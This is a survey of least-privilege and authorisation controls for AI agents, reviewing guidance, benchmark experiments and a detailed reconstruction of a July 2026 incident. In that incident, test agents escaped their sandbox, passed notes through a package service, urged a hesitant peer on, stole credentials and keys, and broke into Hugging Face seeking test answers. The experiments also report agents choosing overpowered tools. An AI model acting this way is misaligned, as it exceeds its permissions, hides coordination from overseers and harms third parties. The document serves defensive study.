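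### Human approval and approval fatigue

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it. A person can notice that a payment makes no sense even though it satisfies every rule. The agencies want designers or operators to decide when approval is required, because an agent that makes that decision can exempt itself. They also want someone to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

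Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several versions of this control in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an agreement on AI safety research priorities. OpenAI's Operator agent asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject a proposed action.

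NIST compares approval fatigue, which it calls consent fatigue, to attacks that send someone login prompts until they approve one. The OpenID Foundation's group argues that approving every action cannot work when an agent performs hundreds or thousands in a session. It wants users to set rules in advance and the authorisation system to enforce them, pausing the agent only in specified cases.

Requiring approval only for payments above a limit saves a manager's attention but leaves more actions unreviewed. Suppose an invoice agent handles 200 bills in a morning and 10 exceed a limit of 5,000. A manager can read 10 requests carefully, but the other 190 payments could total as much as 950,000 without anyone looking at them. Capping the total or checking a random sample would reduce that exposure.

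The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both told NIST it was a core weakness. They also cite Anthropic's data on its own users, which suggest that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A high approval rate may therefore mean that people have changed how they supervise, although interrupting an agent does not help once a payment has gone out.

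The reviewer also needs accurate information. Google DeepMind researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues expect attackers to design harmless-looking summaries that exploit people's trust in automation. If a hijacked agent writes the approval request, the manager may approve something different from what they think. The payment service should therefore show the payee and amount from the actual request instead of relying on the agent's description.

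### What official bodies advise, and on what evidence

NIST's concept paper of February 2026 consists mostly of questions. Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to their own agents. They do not yet cover outside agents from untrusted sources. They ask which controls would prevent a prompt injection and which would limit the damage afterwards, but present no data on either. In a later post that draws on the public comments, NIST argues that most of the problems are old ones and reports that companies and identity vendors agree that agents need their own identities and credentials.

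The OpenID Foundation's group, responding to a separate NIST request about agent security, relied largely on what its members had seen. They reported private equity firms whose AI assistants log in as partners to examine possible deals, and insurers whose agents decide claims under human adjusters' logins. These accounts show that agents use people's logins where mistakes are expensive, but not how common the practice is or how many breaches separate identities would have contained.

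The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and systems should refuse any agent missing from a central register. A central policy system should check every request, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges.

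The agencies support this advice with invented scenarios. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can alter contracts and approve payments. Tokens with narrow permissions and a fresh check on each request would block much of this, but the attacker could still misuse the payments that the agent has to make. The scenario is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen or how much the controls reduce losses. The agencies acknowledge a wider shortage of evidence, writing that gaps in current testing make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible".

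The guidance also suggests requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, but this offers little protection if all of them read the same malicious invoice, particularly if they use the same model. It relies heavily on human approval without discussing approval fatigue. In an August notice about an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended having a person review and approve agents' actions.

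Least privilege is the first of ten principles in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues would set an agent's permissions for its current task and adjust them as the task changes, with explicit authorisation for any increase. The invoice agent would then have no permission to make payments while it was only answering a question about an old bill, whereas under a fixed role it would keep that permission. They make developers responsible for building checks that run before a tool call, the companies that deploy agents responsible for setting the limits, and cloud providers responsible for supplying isolated environments.

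As evidence, they point to agreement among governments and to what AI companies say they already do. Singapore's model framework calls for least privilege, and China's industry ministry advises against letting agents run with administrator privileges. According to OpenAI's documentation, one of its coding agents has network access turned off by default. These examples show that the controls are feasible and that many specialists favour them. They are weaker evidence that the controls work, because the frameworks draw on the same older security principles and sometimes on one another, and a company's description of its product does not measure how many attacks it stopped.

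Bengio and colleagues' controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The researchers explicitly leave out agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue misaligned goals. Their analysis therefore omits one of the more worrying forms of overreach, although narrow permissions would still restrict what such an agent could do.

The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* comes from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. It defines hooks, points in an agent platform where other software can inspect or control what the agent is doing. A company could write a rule once and apply it across platforms while the agents run. For example, a hook could stop the invoice agent from sending a payment after it had read a suspicious document, even though the payment service might know nothing about that document.

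A hook can control only actions that pass through it, so someone who steals the agent's token can bypass it by calling the payment service directly. The service therefore still needs its own checks. OWASP's short description of the standard cites no tests or incidents.

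## What experiments show when agents' permissions are restricted

In most of these experiments, researchers give an agent ordinary tasks in a simulated workplace and plant an attacker's instructions in some of the material it will read. They run the agent with and without a defence and record the attack success rate (the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted) and task completion (the share of tasks in which it does what the user wanted). Both measures are necessary because an agent with no permissions would resist every attack but complete no tasks.

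AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is an early benchmark that researchers still use. Its agents do banking, handle Slack messages, book travel, and manage email, calendars and files. Each attack hides instructions for a separate task, such as an unauthorised payment, in text that one of the agent's tools returns. Researchers often measure how well agents complete the user's task with and without attacks, since a failed attack can still disrupt that work.

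### A policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checking program between the agent and its tools. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the request and the available tools to write a policy listing which tools the agent may call and what inputs it may give them. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.

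The to-do list contains a request to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The model now proposes a policy that also covers reading email and posting to Slack. A solver, which is software that can prove statements about logical rules, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect immediately. This one allows more, so it needs approval. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting permission to that name, which needs no approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the agent tries to comply, the program blocks the call because no rule in the policy allows sending email. It then instructs the agent to continue with the user's task.

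Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. One of the models in their results, Meta-SecAlign-70B, was specially trained to resist prompt injection.

| Agent's model | Test | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |
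| Claude Sonnet 4 | AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% |

On AgentDojo, task completion stayed about the same or fell slightly without an attack, and rose under attack. A cruder defence, which has a model pick the tools the task needs and removes the rest, did worse on both measures. It can only keep or remove a whole tool, so if an agent needs the email tool to email Alice, this defence cannot stop the agent from emailing someone else.

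With updates switched off, the first policy alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, which is 96% of the total reduction. A model writes this policy from the user's request alone, so the attacker has had no chance to influence it.

The solver contributed little to the 1.0% attack success rate, because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Only the model writing the policies kept them from becoming too broad. Refusing every expansion let fewer attacks through, but the agent could then never get past the first step of Alice's list. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed a decision, which should help with approval fatigue. However, the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never approve unrestricted payments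 or an attacker's address.

Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only the access an agent needs for its task. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to choose a particular hotel, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel listings could simply falsify them. This exclusion is reasonable for a test of permissions, but it means that the 1.0% figure mainly covers attacks that need some access beyond what the task requires. Progent also does not check the agent's written answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

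### How fine the limits should be

Progent relies on a language model to judge which permissions a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to give that job to ordinary software. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish, and treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, an optimiser finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every step. The user approves any permissions the agent does not already have. MiniScope then checks each call and forwards it with the user's credentials, which the agent never sees.

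Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that language models had written for ten real applications. They measured the size of the permission sets, the added delay and the effort required of users, but not how many attacks MiniScope stopped. It slowed the agent by 1–6%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At 60%, many people would probably stop reading the confirmation requests.

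In the same study, language models also had to choose the smallest set of permissions themselves. Commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones only 20–34%. Progent gives a model a similar job, but its low attack rates don't show that its policies came close to least privilege. A policy can be much wider than necessary and still leave out the one tool that a benchmark's attacker wants.

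Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. Suppose an agent could do a task with either full access to one mail folder or access to the subject lines of every message. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to decide which is less intrusive. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope makes such choices with a cost model, and its designers do not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

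MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more finely than the scopes it starts from. If the user allows the agent to send email, a hijacked agent can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues accept this limit in order to ask the user fewer questions.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a system that tries to permit only the exact calls a task requires. PAuth sends the user's request to every service involved, and each service uses a language model to work out which call it should expect. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of that balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, along with a record of where the figure came from, so the agent cannot invent a different one. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and rejects any other amount or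 recipient unless the user explicitly approves it.

In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks, 26 of which needed at least five tool calls, and blocked all 634 harmful calls. The harmful calls changed a value, swapped one tool for another or skipped a condition that the user had set. Ordinary OAuth scopes let through every harmful call that used the right tool with the wrong details.

These are the best results of any system here, but they come from a narrow test. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real work, a system that wrongly refuses about 3% of legitimate tasks could still get a perfect score. The harmful calls were variations that the researchers devised themselves. PAuth also requires every service to have a language model that translates requests correctly, and every user to state each task unambiguously and check it before sending. Alice's to-do list would be a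 problem because the user's request does not contain the actions. Sharma and colleagues also assume that each service reports its own data accurately, so a supplier's system could still report an inflated bill.

Coding agents are harder to restrict because one of their tools can run almost any command. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which predicts what a coding task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. Software outside the model checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling on the agent's authority for the whole task. When the agent delegates part of the work, it requests a specific grant for the sub-agent, which can receive only authority derived from that ceiling. CapScope also has to recognise what a command does, for example that a search program only reads files. The prediction will sometimes be too narrow, since the cause of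 a failing build may be in a file that nobody expected.

Much simpler limits can also help. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports a small test with four scenarios. Without limits, agents chose needlessly powerful tools in 40% of runs, followed injected instructions in 90%, and behaved unsafely every time in two scenarios involving untrusted commands or scripts. A list of permitted tools eliminated the needlessly powerful choices, but task success fell by 10%. Policy checks and a cleaned-up running environment eliminated the unsafe behaviour in those two scenarios without reducing task success.

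Against injected instructions, filtering the content that the agent read reduced the rate only to about 50%. Filtering also added about 54 minutes of running time because the agent kept retrying, while policy checks saved about three and a half minutes by cutting out exploratory tool calls. Limits on tools don't depend on recognising a malicious instruction, as filters do, because they block the action whatever prompted it.

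### Tracking where data came from

In the example of Alice's list, Progent's policy lets the agent post any text to the user's Slack account. If the task had been to post in a channel that customers can read, a hijacked agent could have copied a private email into the message while using the correct tool and recipient.

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, address this by tracking data, applying the older theory of information-flow control. Shi and colleagues describe both. CaMeL uses only the user's request to determine the steps of the task and the data that passes between them. If the user asks it to send meeting notes to the team, an instruction hidden in the notes might change the text the team receives, but it cannot add a payment to the plan. FIDES labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and uses the labels to control where the data can go.

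Both systems have drawbacks, according to Shi and colleagues: CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects task completion, while FIDES needs someone to label the data sources in advance. Shi and colleagues are describing rivals to their own system, but these drawbacks follow from the designs. For example, a system that takes its steps only from the user's request will struggle with Alice's list, because the steps are in the email. Zhou and Zhang also note that data-tracking systems depend on accurate labels and on sound rules for when data may leave.

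Data tracking does not stop attacks that use only permitted flows, such as an inflated bill from an approved supplier. Sharma and colleagues similarly criticize payment limits and other standing rules, because a cap allows any amount below it, whatever the user asked for. PAuth combines data tracking with narrow permissions. It limits the agent to one exact call and checks that call using signed records of where each value came from.

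### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Permission checks do not stop an agent from picking a tool with more power than it needs if that tool is permitted. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents do this with no attacker involved. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with one task and six tools that can do it. Three of the six have more power than the task needs. To look up a meeting, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open the user's email and files. The benchmark sometimes makes the less powerful tools fail with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, to test how the agent reacts.

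Six of the eleven models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were more likely to choose a powerful tool after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

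Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce how often it chose overpowered tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing overpowered tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

A simpler idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues suggested giving agents a limited budget for extra permissions and showing them how much of it each permission would use. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested showing this information, but not enforcing the budget. They ran the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models. In some runs, they labelled each tool's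 description with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. In others, they told the agent to use the least powerful tool that would work, or gave it both the labels and the instruction.

The labels alone seemed to work well on the benchmark's main measure, the rate of choosing overpowered tools, which fell from 38.4% to 19.1% with Qwen3.5-397B. Labels showing only response times did not reduce the rate for any model, so the improvement came from the information about the tools' power.

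Most of that improvement comes from how the benchmark counts violations. It stops counting the use of a powerful tool as a violation once the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each of them would work on a second attempt. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful one, which no longer counted as a violation. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

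The table therefore counts every use of a powerful tool, and compares agents that had no guidance with agents that had both kinds.

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | Used a powerful tool: both | Finished without one: no guidance | Finished without one: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
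| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

On the benchmark's own measure, Kimi's rate without guidance was only 18.0%.

Models that used powerful tools less sometimes completed few of their tasks. Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of tasks by any means. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A company might prefer that to a direct change to its database, but someone would then have to finish the task. Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer when it saw the labels, as its use of powerful tools fell from 12.9% to 3.9%. But its completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, and the number of scenarios in which it called a nonexistent tool rose from 96 to 296.

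The exact rates may not transfer well to other settings. On the same scenarios, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, more than four times the rate Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues later found. The two teams ran the models differently, and the later team treats Llama as a special case. The five larger models ranked in the same order in both sets of results.

These experiments weaken the case for leaving unused permissions in place. An agent may use excess access with no attacker involved, just because a service was briefly unavailable. In ToolPrivBench, removing the powerful tools would have prevented every such choice, and the ordinary tools would still have been enough for each task. In real work, a company often can't be sure in advance that the ordinary tools will be enough. Labels and instructions are useful for the powerful tools that have to stay, but an agent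 can ignore them, and an attacker who can edit a tool's description can falsify its label.

### What the attackers in these tests could not do

AgentDojo's original attacks predate Progent, so they were not designed to defeat it. Shi and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of attack that took Progent into account, one of which used an automated tool that several of them had helped to build. Even when they approved every policy expansion automatically, attack success rose only marginally. This is encouraging, but outside attackers would probably be more persistent than Progent's own developers.

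The simulated workplaces are also small. A ToolPrivBench agent has six tools and five turns, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments have longer tasks and larger, partly overlapping sets of tools. A hijacked agent whose token grants access as broad as the GitHub assistant's is more likely to find a harmful combination of tools that the policy's author overlooked.

The results also depend on choices the researchers made. In every AgentDojo task, Shi and colleagues let agents use common read-only tools that the researchers had judged not to be sensitive. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks, but the researchers doubt that even a person could spot such tools without knowing in advance which ones to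 trust. A company would know this if it vetted every tool, but might not if it let employees connect any tool they liked.

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. Zhou and Zhang want tests to examine both what the agent did and what unauthorised effects remain possible. By the second measure, a token that allows 800 kinds of change is worse than a token that allows one, even if every attack in the benchmark fails against both.

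Progent's main results come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Newer models may resist injections better, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, but a more capable agent may also be better at finding ways around a check. Shi and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that when Progent runs as a separate program between the agent and outside services, it cannot control tools built into the agent. Their benchmarks also did not let agents attack the checking software itself, a risk that became harder to dismiss after the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's tests into Hugging Face.

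## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's tests into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider was directing them. Both companies published detailed accounts, so the breach is the best-documented one by AI agents to date.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an online replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

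Almost everything known about the permissions involved comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its key findings. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studying how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

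### A hacking test with fewer safeguards

ExploitGym, the test that led to the intrusion, requires an agent to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden value as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, because it wanted to measure everything its models could do. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to persist at difficult tasks and to collaborate with other agents. Agents running on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, also with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

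The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to start probing their surroundings.

Few companies will run agents under these conditions, so the case is weak evidence of how often an AI office assistant would try to break out. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. The intrusion is better evidence of what happens once an agent does try, because any intruder skilled enough to find an exposed token or an overly broad role can use it.

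The agents were overreaching, since nobody had asked them to touch Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for solutions to cheat with. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents also urged each other to continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover real systems outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This resembles a hijacking, except that the instruction came from an agent in the same group of tests, not an outsider.

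### From a package service to Hugging Face's clusters

The sandboxes had no direct internet access. OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could download packages from the internet. Many workloads (separate runs of a model) used the same Artifactory credential.

In May, agents in training runs began using the service to leave each other notes. The shared credential already let them write files there, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, some had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. On 26 June, agents being tested on ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights with the shared credential.

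The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known route to administrator rights. The company brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), and they had a new message board that afternoon. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as an outside base. The application did not require a login.

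On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that all had write access and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents exploited a flaw in the software that processes datasets to obtain credentials from one of Hugging Face's workers. Later that day, they used a second flaw to run their own commands on workers, and one agent gained full control of an underlying machine.

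From there, the agents relied heavily on credentials they found, which gave them access to an internal database, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and its private network. Shortly before midnight, an agent obtained the credential of a connector, a program that manages access to the clusters. Agents also stole a signing key, which let them forge tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine. By 13 July, they had downloaded four private code repositories.

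The agents gained access to five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's timeline. Hugging Face found no effect on the models, datasets or software packages that its customers use. OpenAI reports that an agent modified one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories and proposed a change, which never reached production. But according to noze, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access and found no unauthorised changes. The branch that held the proposed change no longer exists, which may explain the difference.

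The agents were partly responsible for the lack of destruction. According to Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline, they ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026). The lack of destruction therefore does not show that permissions would have prevented it.

### Which controls failed and which held

| Control | What happened | How long it held |
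|---|---|---|
| Shared credential for OpenAI's package service | Failed: agents that should have been separate used it to exchange messages | Never blocked messages; OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5–6 July |
| Administrator check on the package service | Failed on 26 June, held after the repair, then failed again through a different flaw | About a week after the repair, until 13 July |
| Network limits around OpenAI's sandboxes | Refused a direct connection, but agents got out through the package service | About 47 hours after the repair |
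| Hugging Face user tokens | Failed: 14 tokens with write access were public | Still valid when an agent found them on 10 July |
| Boundary around Hugging Face's workers | Failed: workers gave up credentials, then ran the agents' commands | About 11.5 hours between the first leaked credentials and the first command |
| Separation between Hugging Face's clusters | Failed: one connector credential opened several clusters | Roughly 6.5 to 8 hours after the first command on a worker |
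| Hugging Face's private network | Failed: it admitted agents that had a stolen key | About an hour after agents took the key |
| Role attached to a worker machine's credential | Held: refused one agent's requests for wider cluster data and secrets | No recorded failure, but other credentials opened secrets |
| Isolation between customers on Modal | Held: agents controlled one customer's container but not the platform | Throughout |

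The 47 hours overstate how well OpenAI's repaired network limits worked, because the cybersecurity tests were paused for much of that time. The administrator check withstood more pressure. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long package-service tokens without having to identify themselves. They tried to turn this access into administrator rights, but did not succeed until more than three and a half days later. That delay was a success for authorisation, although the repair had closed only one route.

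The worker machine's credential is a good example of least privilege. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained it after getting a worker to run code. The agent could use it to read information about that machine and the program on it, but the cluster refused requests for wider listings and for Kubernetes secrets, the passwords and keys stored in the software that manages the cluster. Other agents reached secrets with other credentials. By 19:32 on 11 July, less than three and a half hours after the first command on a worker, they had found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories.

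The table may make the controls look weaker than they were, because published accounts of a breach focus on the steps that worked. Fortune reports that most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed. The controls will have blocked some of these, but others may have failed because of bad guesses or faulty commands, and the total does not separate them.

### Needed, excess and unauthorised access

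The agents needed permission to install packages. Wijk and colleagues found that the minimal permissions required for this also let agents post to the July message board. Artifactory is not specifically designed to keep its users' activity apart. OpenAI therefore could not have closed this message board just by removing permissions that the agents did not need.

The earlier message board is harder to classify. The shared credential let agents write files where other agents could read them. Downloading a package should not normally require this, so the write access was probably more than the agents needed.

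Most of the later steps used unauthorised access. The agents exploited flaws to gain administrator rights over the package service and a route to the open internet, neither of which they had been given. The 14 user tokens belonged to other people. The agents had no legitimate access to Hugging Face, so everything they did with its workers, database, private network and clusters was unauthorised. Permissions therefore did not confine the damage to the access that the agents needed for their test. According to noze, the intrusion ended on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

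However, a stolen account could also have too much access. According to noze, a provisioning error had put the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights. An agent using that account had unauthorised access because the credential was stolen, and that access extended so far because the account had more permissions than the connector needed. A company investigating a breach like this one has to ask both how the intruder got the credential and why the account had so much access.

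The same question applies to the 14 tokens. Some of their owners may have needed write access to publish datasets, while others may only have wanted to download files. Any owners who only wanted to download files had tokens with more access than they needed, even before an agent found them.

### What different credentials might have changed

Nobody has rerun the incident with other settings, so any answer about what would have stopped it is inference from the published timelines.

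The connector is the clearest argument for narrower roles. If each cluster had required its own credential, limited to the connector's ordinary work, stealing one would plausibly not have given administrator rights on several clusters. The two companies' accounts differ on what the agents gained at this step. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, they gained full administrative access to several clusters. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent but read-only access to an inventory of one cluster, after the agent had listed about 54 possible destinations. Even in OpenAI's account, the connector exposed information about systems that a compromised worker did not need for its job.

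A narrower connector would still have left the agents with other options. They already had full control of at least one machine. According to noze, they had also created a group of self-restarting programs across eleven machines. A better role would probably have slowed their spread and reduced what they could change, but it would not have removed them.

With short lifetimes, the 14 user tokens might have expired before 10 July and been useless to the agents. Requiring a private key with each token would also have stopped anyone who had copied only the tokens from using them. If the tokens had been read-only, the agents could not have used them to upload the dataset that exposed the first worker's credentials. The exposed tokens made the attack easier, but the agents might have managed without them by opening their own account, since Hugging Face lets people sign up online.

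Short credential lifetimes would have helped much less once the agents controlled workers. Some of the credentials they took from the workers were already temporary, and the agents used them before they expired. An agent posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. A five-minute token would have expired by then, but an agent running commands on a worker could often have obtained a new one from the same place.

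The internal database had weaker protection. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by a company that sells identity software, reports that an agent logged in with a static password six minutes after gaining full control of a machine. The password was stored in the worker's environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Delinea argues that credentials stored this way have no access control, expiry or record of who read them. Short-lived credentials would have limited how long a copy remained useful, but they probably would not have stopped an agent that already controlled a worker entitled to use the database. Hugging Face found no writes to the database from the compromised machines.

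A company can make tokens expire after a few minutes, but anyone with the signing key can keep making new ones. Hugging Face had stored a signing key among cluster secrets that the agents could read. Moving it to a service that signs tokens without revealing the key would have helped more than shortening the tokens' lifetimes. A compromised program could still have abused its permission to request signatures, so the service would have needed narrow rules of its own.

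OpenAI's repairs in early July came closest to testing separate credentials. After the company removed the shared package-service credential from new workloads, agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board within three days. This suggests that the shared credential was not essential, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI changed several settings at once. Some of the agents also ran on a model that had trained while the first message board existed, so they may have learned to look for one.

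Separate credentials would have made it easier for OpenAI to trace an action to one workload and revoke only that workload's access. They would probably not have prevented the escalation of 26 June, because the flaw turned an ordinary credential into an administrator's and presumably would have done the same to one that belonged to a single agent.

Preventing the breakout from OpenAI would have required isolation or patched software. Patching alone could not have stopped the first attacks on Artifactory, because the flaws were unknown until the agents found them. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's notes for a later release credit OpenAI staff with reporting eight security flaws. A package service with no route to the internet, loaded in advance with approved software, would plausibly have kept the agents inside. Giving each workload its own copy of the service would have removed the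 shared place for messages. On 19 July, agents escaped a container on OpenAI's systems through a publicly known Linux flaw, and faster patching might have prevented that escape.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the cause was a familiar isolation failure, because every supposedly isolated agent could reach the same component, which had network access. noze puts more weight on identity, pointing to the connector, the readable signing key and the exposed private-network key. Horatau's explanation better fits the breakout from OpenAI's tests, which came first. noze's fits the spread inside Hugging Face, but not the entry, which depended on flaws in the dataset software. If isolation had held at OpenAI, the agents would not have reached Hugging Face's badly configured credentials, though another intruder still could have.

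### The alerts and what staff did with them

OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the messages were.

On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package service, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop. Nobody cut off the agents' administrator access, and they kept it for another eight days, until the crash led responders to find an unauthorised account.

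Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected the intrusion, according to noze, but nobody connected the alerts or raised their priority while the attack was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a system that uses language models to sort security alerts eventually linked them. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

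Hugging Face had to work out which credentials the agents had stolen before it could revoke them. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran an open model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

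The agents were also still active at OpenAI. On 13 July, they stole the package service's signing key and forged administrator credentials. Identity records helped to uncover the intrusion, but not until six days later. The first alert to lead to a response came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by accounts connected with the service.

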